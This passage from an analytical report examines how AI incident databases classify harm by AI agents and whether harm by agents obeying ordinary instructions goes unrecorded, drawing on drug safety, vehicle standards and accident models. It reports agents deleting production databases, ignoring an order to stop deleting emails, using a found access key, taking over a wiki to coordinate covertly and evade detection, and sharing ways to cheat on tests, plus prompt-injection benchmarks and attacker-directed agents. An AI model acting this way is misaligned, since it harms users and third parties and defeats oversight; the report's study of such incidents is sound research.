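| Why the backups went too | Railway kept them on the same storage volume as the data | Not explained | Not explained |
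| Confirmation before deletion | Railway's API required none | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Recovery | A three-month-old backup, with no solution yet for the rest | Railway helped recover the data | Not mentioned |
| Wording of the instruction | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |

Crane put more blame on Railway's design than on the agent. The AIID record lists Railway's API among the systems involved, but names only Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. A researcher who searches those two fields for companies whose products contributed to harm would miss Railway.

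The OECD's summary omits more and also changes the story. By Crane's account, the agent did not misinterpret its task but ran into an obstacle and decided, "entirely on its own initiative", to remove it by deleting a storage volume. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports the same. The entry lists real estate among the affected industries, perhaps because the summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform". The summary does not mention the recovery either, probably because the software writes each summary when it adds the event, and news of the recovery came later.

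MIT's labels on the AIID page list the AI as the main cause, the intent as "unintentional", and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". These labels are reasonable here, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the news story left out the wording of the task, which is the most important evidence for that judgement, so neither the AIID's editors nor the OECD's software could have found it there. The AIID does link to Crane's original post.

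### The Agent Incident Registry

AIR is the only one of the five built specifically for agents. Enkrypt AI hosts it and, in *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), compares it to CVE, the system that gives each known software vulnerability a permanent number. Kumar and colleagues describe the collection as it stood on 5 September 2026.

The curators searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. To be included, a case needs at least one source that the curators have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. They quarantine unsupported leads, of which there were 52 at the time, and exclude them from every count. A quotation proves that a source made a claim, but not that the claim is true.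 Thirty of the records rest on secondary reports, and the curators mark these as medium confidence.

AIR excludes deepfakes, studies of biased output and software that only ranks or screens people. It includes unexploited weaknesses in agents and failures by physical machines. One record can cover a single event, a campaign or a vulnerability, so an attack on thousands of people counts the same as an attack on one person.

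The curators mark harm as realized only if a real party suffered a real consequence. They classify the Replit deletion as realized harm. They classify EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer.

They record separately how each event came to light, using four disclosure classes:

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
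|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An attack or attempted attack that someone observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | An event that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A vulnerability or threat that someone reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | A researcher's test | 86 | 3 |

A case's class does not indicate whether harm occurred. In one research demonstration, the curators marked the harm as realized because code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part.

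Another field gives the AI system's causal role. The agent itself acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and the source had only elicited a response from it in 2. The field distinguishes an agent that deletes a file from a chatbot that persuades someone to delete it. This distinction is often hard to make, and the curators flagged 113 assignments as debatable.

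The 92 safety failures are the natural place to look for harmful successes. The paper's breakdown implies that a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, acted in 38 of them. In another 44, the system that acted was not generative, and essentially all of these systems were physical machines, such as self-driving vehicles. In the remaining 10, the AI system did not act. The 38 generative cases, 34 of which involved realized harm, are the part of AIR most relevant to software agents. But the safety-failure class establishes only that there was no attacker, so it does not separate malfunctions from any harmful successes. The paper's examples include destructive commands and "uncommanded publication", which sound more like agents exceeding their instructions than following them.

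### Does AIR record whether the agent obeyed?

The fields that Kumar and colleagues list include how independently the agent acted, what started the event, which part of the system was involved and what safeguards the source mentions, but none shows whether the agent followed its instruction. The Replit agent, for example, counts as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task that a user had given it.

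Two of AIR's labels come close to describing agents that follow their instructions and cause harm. Both come from a list of ten risks for AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely but "within its granted privileges". "Rogue Agents" includes agents that behave harmfully outside their intended function or authorised scope. A search for safety failures with the tool-misuse label would probably find some agents that followed their instructions and caused harm. It would also find agents that ignored an order, because an agent can do so while using only tools it has permission to use.

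Adding more fields would not solve this on its own, because AIR's curators can record only what the published accounts contain, and those accounts tend to describe the damage in more detail than the permissions. AIR has a field for the agent's access to tools, which is "unknown" in all 487 records. Too few sources had usable information on authority or on whether the damage could be reversed. In 390 records, the source does not include whether a safeguard worked.

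### A test in which every failure needs an attacker

AIR also helps check what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of agents' resistance to prompt injection. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call on with each of 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task and the tool's response contains the attacker's instruction.

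Kumar and colleagues then matched the tools to the 12 kinds of system in AIR. They assigned 434 cases to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents, leaving the other nine kinds with none. The more important gap is that all 1,054 cases depend on an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database or flood an API while following its principal's instructions. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for this by varying the agent's workload, permissions, environment and means of recovery, without adding hostile content.

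The comparison covers only one benchmark, which contains only attacks because it was designed to test hidden ones. The result is a good reason not to treat resistance to prompt injection as general evidence of safety. It does not show that agent testing as a whole lacks cases without an attacker, since BLIND-ACT and much of OS-Blind already include them.

### The 24 percent figure

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24 percent) involved realized harm. Because the 336 are published records rather than runs of an agent, this percentage does not measure how likely an agent is to cause harm.

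The share of records that involve realized harm depends heavily on who publishes. The largest block, 75 records, comes from a single security research site, embracethered.com, and none of them involve realized harm. Without that site, the share is 31 percent (81 of 261). If the site published another 75 demonstrations, the share would fall to 20 percent (81 of 411), even though agents would be no safer. Without the ten largest sources, the share is 40 percent.

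The same problem affects comparisons within AIR. Realized harm appears in 54 percent of the main records about fully autonomous systems and 8 percent of those about assistants, but the two groups contain different kinds of records. Most of the records about assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve realized harm, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems are attacks or safety failures. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full collection as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes, they got 45 percent for fully autonomous systems and 42 percent for assistants. Autonomy may still increase risk, but the AIR data are not enough to establish that.

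One curator made or settled the first set of labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This check can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two people working independently would have agreed. The curators searched in English. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in how dangerous agents appear. Their decision to keep demonstrations out of the harm count works against that interest, and they warn repeatedly against reading the figures as rates. They planned a corrections process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the collection.

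### Why public reports give no rates

AIR's problem is common to every database built from public reports. The number of records N depends on three things:

N = R × h × p

The expected number of records in a database is R × h × p, where R is the number of agent runs, h is the share of runs that cause harm, and p is the chance that a harmful run is recorded. Suppose agents complete 2 million runs. If 1 in 10,000 causes harm and 5 percent of the harmful runs are recorded, the database gains 10 records. It also gains 10 if 1 in 1,000 causes harm and only 0.5 percent of the harmful runs are recorded, even though harm is ten times as common.

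Public databases supply only N. Developers and deployers may know R, the missing denominator, for their own products. Calculating h from N and R also requires p, which changes with press attention, the law and what editors choose to look for.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives an example from the AIID, which gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. After reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton searched local coverage and worked backwards through earlier cases. The cluster reflects where an editor looked, and similar clusters might appear in other countries if someone searched them as carefully. In the same period, 11 of the new numbers fell into Atherton's group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse and 27 into the group for scams and impersonation, but this does not mean that scams were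 more than twice as common.

The OECD publishes one percentage, the share of all AI news events that are incidents or hazards, and notes that it has fallen. The denominator is news coverage, so a large enough increase in articles about new products would lower the percentage even if agents were causing more harm.

Comparing two kinds of harm within one database doesn't require knowing R if both arise from the same runs, but p must still be equal for both. It probably differs between events like the Replit deletion and the price-monitoring case, because only the first gives the principal a reason to complain.

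## Do these databases miss harm done by obedient agents?

None of the five databases has a rule that excludes harm by an agent that followed its instructions. If such cases are missing, either they were never added or their labels don't show that the agent was following instructions. A study by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, is a useful starting point because it covers what caused the harm in each AIID incident it examined.

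### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, divides the causes into six mechanisms. Only the first three in the table are intentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | 4chan users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
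| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Prompts that got ChatGPT to explain how to commit crimes |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers who ruled more than half of a set of English tests invalid, although the voice software had flagged an implausible 97 percent of all recordings |
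| Integration harm | A working system causes harm as a side effect of where it is used | A Starbucks scheduling tool that made workers' hours unpredictable |

CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 AIID incidents, tracing the "chain of harm" in each, meaning the events that led from the system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from recurring patterns in these chains. But CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted.

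AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents, someone had apparently meant to cause harm, but too little was known about the model to tell harm by design from misuse. There were also confirmed cases of each. The numbers do not add up to 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms.

The AI Incident Database records harm by design and misuse, neither of which requires a malfunction, so it does cover harm by systems that do what their users want, including agents. On its *AI agent systems* page, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude followed the attackers' orders, has 34 reports, while the Replit deletion has five.

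Journalists and editors notice harm done by obedient AI agents when the person giving the instructions is a spy or a thief, so the databases don't miss all such harm. The suspected gap is in cases where a person gives an ordinary instruction that they are entitled to give, and the agent harms someone else by following it.

### Integration harm

Of the six mechanisms, integration harm is the closest to harm done by obedient agents. Hoffmann uses the term for harm that occurs when a system works as intended and nobody means it to cause harm, attacks it, or misuses it.

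Starbucks' scheduling tool matched shifts to the number of customers it predicted. This saved the company money, but workers often got their schedules at short notice and their weekly hours varied widely. During the coronavirus pandemic, search engines promoted anti-vaccine misinformation by ranking pages in their usual way.

Chicago's police department introduced ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire from its sound, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the following six years, twice as many as before. Officers responding to alerts were unavailable for other work, so police were sent to 911 calls later, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. A log of any single alert would not have shown that other callers waited longer. Evaluators could see the harm only by comparing response times before and after the system was introduced.

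The price-monitoring agent would fit this category well, but integration harm differs from harmful success. Integration harm usually comes from a whole deployment, whereas a harmful success is an event in which an agent carried out a particular instruction. Hoffmann also doesn't ask whether the deployer had the authority to delegate the task. Finally, integration harm has to be unintended, while a retailer who knows about the supplier's slowdown and doesn't care could still be responsible for a harmful success.

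Hoffmann warns that integration harm "might be underrepresented" in the AIID because the database depends on journalism, which favours striking events and topics already under debate. The suspicion is reasonable, but the random sample cannot confirm it because it came from the same database. Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintended when the intent was unclear, which would increase integration harm's share by moving some borderline cases into it from harm by design.

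### How labels can hide a case

Even a recorded case can be hard to find if its label gives the wrong cause. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* covers the study that introduced BLIND-ACT, the benchmark in which agents pursued goals regardless of the consequences. The entry's AI-generated explanation refers to "realized harm from the AI systems' malfunction or misuse". Both the harm and its stated cause are doubtful. The agents worked on a simulated desktop, so they harmed no real party, and some went ahead because the user had asked them to. The entry's other fields, such as industry, harm type and business function, do not cover whether an agent followed its instructions. A researcher who relied on the explanation would count the study as evidence of malfunction.

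The monitor's explanations also vary for a single event. In 2026, agents linked to OpenAI took over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it as a message board. Three OECD entries cover the takeover:

- *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) attributes the harm to the agents' "use" and dates the event to spring 2024.
- *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) refers to "use and malfunction" and gives a starting date of May 2023.
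- *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the event with an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and refers to "malfunction and misuse".

The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page dates the incident to 24 May 2026, so both OECD years are probably wrong. Anyone counting malfunctions from these entries would get a different total depending on which one they read.

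The OECD explains the Melbourne gym case by saying that the agent was "used and misused". "Misused" looks too strong given the order of events in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). Andrew Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had tested the idea by removing the person in first place. Bird had only asked a question, which is different from setting out to misuse the agent.

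Some "malfunction" labels are right. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an OpenClaw agent to stop deleting emails, and it carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* calls this a malfunction because the agent ignored a safety rule that Yue had set. Other labels can't be checked from the summary. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) says a British government lab's agent "malfunctioned" when it tried to get malicious code into open-source software, but the summary omits what the lab had told the agent to do.

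The monitor has also recorded at least one case of ordinary operation that imposed costs on others. OECD's *AI Training Overloads Put Online Infrastructure at Risk* (2025) covers crawlers that raised Wikimedia's costs. Its summary describes a "growing digital infrastructure hazard", even though Wikimedia was already paying more and the OECD's definition counts financial loss as harm. The case reached the monitor because Wikimedia complained publicly, which many smaller websites would not do.

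Human editors can shift responsibility too. According to the AIID's title for Incident 1424, a Claude Code agent "reportedly deleted" the infrastructure and database of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. One source for the incident, stored as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), is a blog post by the agent's user, Alexey Grigorev, titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS". Both descriptions may be fair, but the AIID's title places responsibility on the agent, while Grigorev took it himself.

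These examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give an error rate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check of the tracker's labels, in which two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents for comparison with the model's answers. Ten incidents spread over seven types of risk cannot show how well the model recognises an unusual category such as harm by an obedient agent.

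### Twenty recent agent incidents

The table below sorts 20 agent incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by whether the agent followed its instructions. They are the highest-numbered incidents on the database's page for AI agent systems in late November 2026, and they run from 1784 to 1846.

"Followed" means the agent or tool apparently did what the person directing it wanted, even if that person was an attacker. "Exceeded" means it did something its user or operator almost certainly did not want. Almost all of these incidents were classified from their titles alone.

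| Instruction | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Followed (8) | 1789, 1794, 1795, 1796, 1815, 1817, 1834, 1846 | In seven, people used AI agents or tools to get into other organisations' systems. In one, a coding assistant saved commands that its users had approved |
| Exceeded (3) | 1799, 1802, 1808 | Agents exposed private images or login credentials |
| Unclear (9) | 1784, 1797, 1800, 1803, 1804, 1805, 1807, 1810, 1828 | Agents got into systems, used other people's credentials or resources, or disrupted a service, but the title does not give their instructions |

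The table is an illustration, not an estimate of how often agents obey. Its 20 incidents are a recent set rather than a random sample, and they include clusters about OpenAI's test agents and a hacking tool called ARTEX. Someone else might also classify several of them differently.

The unclear row is the largest. Its titles tend to describe what the agent did without permission rather than what its principal had asked it to do. Incident 1804, for example, is about an OpenAI training agent that used an access key it had found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent presumably exceeded its authority, but the title does not show whether it also broke an instruction.

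Seven of the eight incidents in the "followed" row involve people directing AI at systems they apparently had no right to enter, so they are not harmful successes. The exception is Incident 1846, in which Claude Code stored commands that users had approved for reuse, including any credentials in them, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page. Some users then published the settings files. Researchers found 31,088 distinct secrets in public GitHub repositories, of which 5,343 still worked when detected. The assistant saved what the users had approved, and their organisations were exposed as a result. But saving a setting is hardly pursuing a goal, and storing credentials in such a file may just be poor design.

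A fuller description does not always show whether an obedient agent caused the harm. The same page reports that in Incident 1672, software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which erased data from his live database because the project's existing test settings mistakenly pointed to it. The agent went beyond the request, but running tests and cleaning up afterwards is ordinary work for a coding agent.

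The closest match to a harmful success in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is *Incident 1470*, which is outside this group of 20. It concerns DisMech, a GitHub project of the Monarch Initiative. The maintainers ran an agent to help organise the project's information. The agent completed a beginner-friendly task on dyslexia that was meant to help a new contributor learn, so a newcomer lost the chance to practise. The agent apparently did the work it was there to do, and the maintainers were entitled to delegate that work.

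The AIID recorded this harm even though it was small, so its editors do not reject such cases on principle. It probably helped that everything happened on a public page, where the contributor could see who had done the task. The supplier in the price-monitoring case would have seen only anonymous traffic.

### The case for worrying about broken systems instead

Raji and colleagues argued almost the opposite in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They wrote that policy debates too readily assume that AI systems work and skip to how people should use them. Many deployed systems cannot do what their makers promise, and policymakers neglect the resulting harm. A campaign to record harm by successful agents could make this neglect worse.

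Hoffmann's sample gives them some support, since AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. Malfunctions can also be hard to detect. The Arkansas algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so its calculations were wrong for more than 19 percent of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. An undetected malfunction can therefore go unrecorded for the same reason as a harmful success, because the people affected see only the result.

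Their argument is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "worked as intended". A company facing a complaint may prefer that explanation to admitting a defect, and an editor who accepts it without evidence could record a real malfunction as harm caused by a working system. Even ShotSpotter belongs under integration harm only if its alerts were accurate enough for the system to count as working.

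But the 89 incidents come from the same news-based database, which may under-record harm by obedient systems, so they do not show that failures cause more harm. Raji and colleagues could be right that broken systems deserve more attention, and databases could still miss harm by systems that work. Editors can help with both problems by recording what each system was supposed to do and what it did.

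### Missing or merely rare?

Since a count of records cannot show whether harmful successes are rare or just seldom recorded, a test would have to start outside the databases. Suppose a group of website operators investigated every loss that agents caused them in a year, without first checking which ones were already public. They might get one of these results:

| | Malfunctions found | Of these, in a database | Harmful successes found | Of these, in a database |
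|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes are missing | 100 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Successes are rare | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

In the first result, a malfunction is ten times as likely as a harmful success to be recorded. In the second, the databases record a fifth of each, and harmful successes are less common. Harmful successes could also be both less likely to be recorded and less common. The operators would have to look equally hard for both kinds of case, or they would repeat the databases' bias.

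Nobody appears to have done this for obedient agents, but discoveries about OpenAI's agents show how much can be missing. After the DseWiki takeover became public, independent researchers looked for traces elsewhere and found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, according to Fortune (2026). Agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' activity and said it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach, according to a Reuters article carried by Euronext.

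A partial outage of Wikimedia's Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search its database of facts, resembles the price-monitoring case. The outage happened in May 2026, but Wikimedia did not publicly connect it to OpenAI's agents until 5 October, and even then described the connection only as possible, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries. For almost five months, an incident database had no public reason to list the outage as harm involving AI.

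These cases are good evidence that public records of agent activity were incomplete. They are weaker evidence that harm done by obedient agents is especially likely to go unrecorded, because OpenAI's agents had also been making unauthorised edits and sharing ways to cheat on tests. An agent doing routine work would plausibly be even less likely to attract investigators, but these cases do not prove it.

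Better disclosure by developers may not close the gap either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wiki takeover a case of misalignment and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. The company was working on a framework for reporting misalignment, which Fortune describes as an AI system's failure to follow human intentions. If the framework uses that meaning, it would cover the wiki takeover, but a developer could follow it fully without reporting an agent that overloaded a supplier's API while giving its user exactly what they wanted.

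## How do medicine and engineering record harm when nothing has failed?

A drug can injure a patient who takes it as prescribed, and a car can be dangerous when all its parts work. Medicine and engineering have therefore had to find ways to record harm without waiting for someone to find a mistake. Outside investigators have also identified harm in US hospitals and then measured how much of it had been reported, a check that agent databases lack.

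### Harm at normal doses

In 1972, the World Health Organization defined an adverse drug reaction as a response to a drug that is "noxious and unintended" and that occurs "at doses normally used in man" to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, or to change how the body works. *Pharmacovigilance*, a page from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), still describes the definition as well accepted.

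Correct use is therefore part of the definition. If a patient takes an antibiotic as prescribed and develops a severe rash, the doctor can report the rash without implying that anyone chose the wrong drug or that the factory made a bad batch. A later European Union definition, which the Philippine FDA quotes in its list of terms, adds overdoses, misuse and medication errors. It also includes reactions from exposure at work, so it can cover a nurse who handles a drug but never takes it. Her case is the closest equivalent to a third party being harmed by someone else's AI agent.

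Drug safety also separates noticing harm from explaining it. The Indian Pharmacopoeia Commission's *Glossary of Terms* defines an adverse event as any unwelcome medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. It becomes an adverse drug reaction when someone suspects a causal link. The EU definition requires "at least a reasonable possibility" of such a link.

Suppose the patient's rash appears on the third day of treatment, and the patient has also just changed washing powder. The rash is an adverse event. It becomes a suspected reaction when the doctor thinks the antibiotic could be responsible. The doctor reports it, and assessors can then compare the report with others about the same drug. Fifty similar reports might settle whether the antibiotic causes rashes, which a single report may never do. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval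 safety data* (2025) contains the current international standards for handling individual reports.

The AI Incident Database has a stricter test than drug reporting does, because its editors need evidence that an AI system probably caused the harm. A supplier whose API slows down under a flood of automated queries could suspect an agent on the first day, but might need weeks to show that one was probably responsible. The Wikidata outage would also pass the drug-reporting test more easily, because Wikimedia has said only that it was possibly linked to OpenAI's agents.

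When people can report harm on suspicion alone, many reports are mistaken. Drug assessors can cope with this partly because thousands of patients take the same product at similar doses, so a real effect tends to recur. Agents are harder to compare, since two copies of the same agent can have different instructions and permissions. A supplier receiving an agent's queries also may not know whose agent it is, whereas a doctor reporting a reaction knows the name of the drug.

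### A car that works as designed

Car makers have a separate standard for harm that occurs without a fault. The ISO 26262 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, on the assumption that their intended function is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers cases in which that assumption is wrong. The hazard may come from an incomplete specification, or from a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough for the situation.

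One of the standard's examples is mode confusion, in which a driver thinks an automated function is on when it is off. Suppose the driver looks away from the road and the car drifts out of its lane. The steering and software may have worked as specified, so a search for faults could find nothing. Engineers applying ISO 21448 would instead examine how the car shows which mode it is in. Someone using a coding agent could make the same mistake by thinking it was only planning changes when it had permission to make them.

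ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The definition of harmful success excludes malfunctions, attacks and malicious instructions for similar reasons. ISO 21448 does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, and a careless principal is similar. The AI Incident Database's guide for editors has no equivalent category.

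The category is broader than harmful success, however. A car that cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight may have no fault in the engineers' sense, but most people would say it had failed. ISO acknowledges that such insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because they need different remedies. Malfunctions and harmful successes also need different remedies.

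ISO 21448 is mainly a guide to design and testing. It also covers vehicles already on the road, which manufacturers are supposed to monitor for incidents of this kind, but it doesn't create a public record of them.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a more general account of such accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with the traditional view of an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts. In the traditional view, investigators can look for the broken link and strengthen it.

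That approach is of little use in one of the handbook's cases, from the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's movement triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed, and much of the disruption affected people who had nothing to do with the rental company.

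STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and receives feedback about the results. An accident can happen because nobody set the right limit, because the feedback was missing or misleading, or because an action was wrong for the circumstances. Component failure is only one possible reason for losing control.

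Leveson and Thomas give an example of how this can change the remedy. A university owned a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking. In a real aircraft, pilots feel the nose dip slightly as they come to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The best solution was to change the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals. Similarly, the price-monitoring agent receives the prices it requests but may receive no information about how heavily it is loading the supplier's API.

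The handbook also distinguishes control from obedience. Pilots normally follow air traffic control, but they can disregard an instruction when safety requires it. By the same reasoning, an agent's obedience does not show that its principal had the situation under control.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that applies STAMP to a system before an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control relationships, and look for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming worst-case surroundings. There are four types, and the table applies them to the retailer's agent. The action is repeated price checking, and the hazards are:

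- H1: the agent's traffic exceeds what the supplier's API can serve;
- H2: the retailer is working from out-of-date prices.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The agent makes no checks while the supplier is changing its prices | H2 |
| The controller takes the action | The agent checks many times a second while the API is near capacity | H1 |
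| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent starts a large round of checks in the supplier's busiest hour instead of waiting until evening | H1 |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps checking after it has all the prices the retailer needs | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas write each entry in five parts: who acts, which type applies, what the action is, in what context it is unsafe, and which hazard it leads to. None of these depends on whether anything malfunctioned. If an agent checks an API many times a second while the API is near capacity, the entry is the same whether the agent is following its instructions exactly or ignoring a limit. Analysts look for the reason in the next step, so they describe the dangerous behaviour before they decide whose fault it was.

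The method's results still depend on who chooses the losses. Leveson and Thomas allow for any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but a retailer analysing its own agent might list out-of-date prices as the only loss. Checking prices as often as possible would then look safe.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that systems containing AI can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". Their framework covers a simple arrangement and does not yet fully address systems with several agents or no single controller, so it leaves out cases like the website that thousands of agents overload by each sending one request a minute. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns hazards into requirements,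 including that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which investigators use after an accident, is the more relevant tool for an incident database. But CAST needs much more information than a news story usually provides. An editor who knows only that an agent deleted a database cannot work out what feedback the agent had or who should have set its limits.

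### Why AI device reports mostly say "malfunction"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE's reports on devices that use AI.

US rules require a report of a death or serious injury if a medical device may have caused or contributed to it. Poor design, inadequate labelling and user error all count as possible factors, so a device that worked can still be the subject of a report. When nobody is seriously hurt, manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but they generally do not have to report a minor problem caused by a working device.

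Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Of these, 857 (90.88 percent) had the event type "malfunction", 84 had "injury" and 2 had "death". Among reports on devices without AI, 77.05 percent had the event type "malfunction".

The database offers only three event types (death, injury and malfunction), so a report in which nobody was hurt will normally be labelled a malfunction. The figures therefore do not show that nine in ten problems with AI devices come from malfunctions. Some of the "malfunctions" were plainly user errors. One user of a blood glucose monitor had put in an expired cartridge of test strips, and according to another report, the user had misused the device. The death and injury labels can mislead too. In both "death" reports, the information given did not connect the death with the device, and one "injury" followed an analyst's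 mistake in reading a heart scan.

Glucose monitors and systems that identify microbes account for 594 of the 943 reports. Without them, the share of malfunctions is still 89 percent (310 of 349), so they do not explain why it is high. But they weaken the comparison with other devices, because a glucose monitor and a hip implant go wrong in different ways whether or not AI is involved.

MAUDE does hold more specific information. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted MAUDE reports into 27 categories of device problem, including one for software. But many reports of AI devices lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general.

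Some harm would go unreported even if everyone filled in the form perfectly. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nothing has necessarily gone wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients, and only 30 have the disease. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single patient's result shows it, and a doctor who sees a few of these patients has no event to report. ShotSpotter's effect on other emergency calls was likewise not visible in any single call.

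Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every quarter if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. These updates would not depend on anyone noticing an individual event, though a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about.

### What hospital staff thought they should report

Even with a good form, people won't report a case if they don't think it belongs there. The best evidence comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose office audits the department's programmes, including Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

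The inspectors had already drawn a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors reviewed the suspicious ones. The doctors identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. An event counted whether or not it involved an error. The inspectors then asked the hospitals which events their incident reporting systems had captured, and received answers for 293.

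All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), those systems had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14 percent, and missed the other 86 percent. Hospital administrators judged that staff had not seen 62 percent of all events as reportable. (The HHS Office of Inspector General's web summary gives 61 percent.) Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. The administrators gave these reasons for the 62 percent:

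| Why staff did not see the event as reportable | Share of all events |
|---|---|
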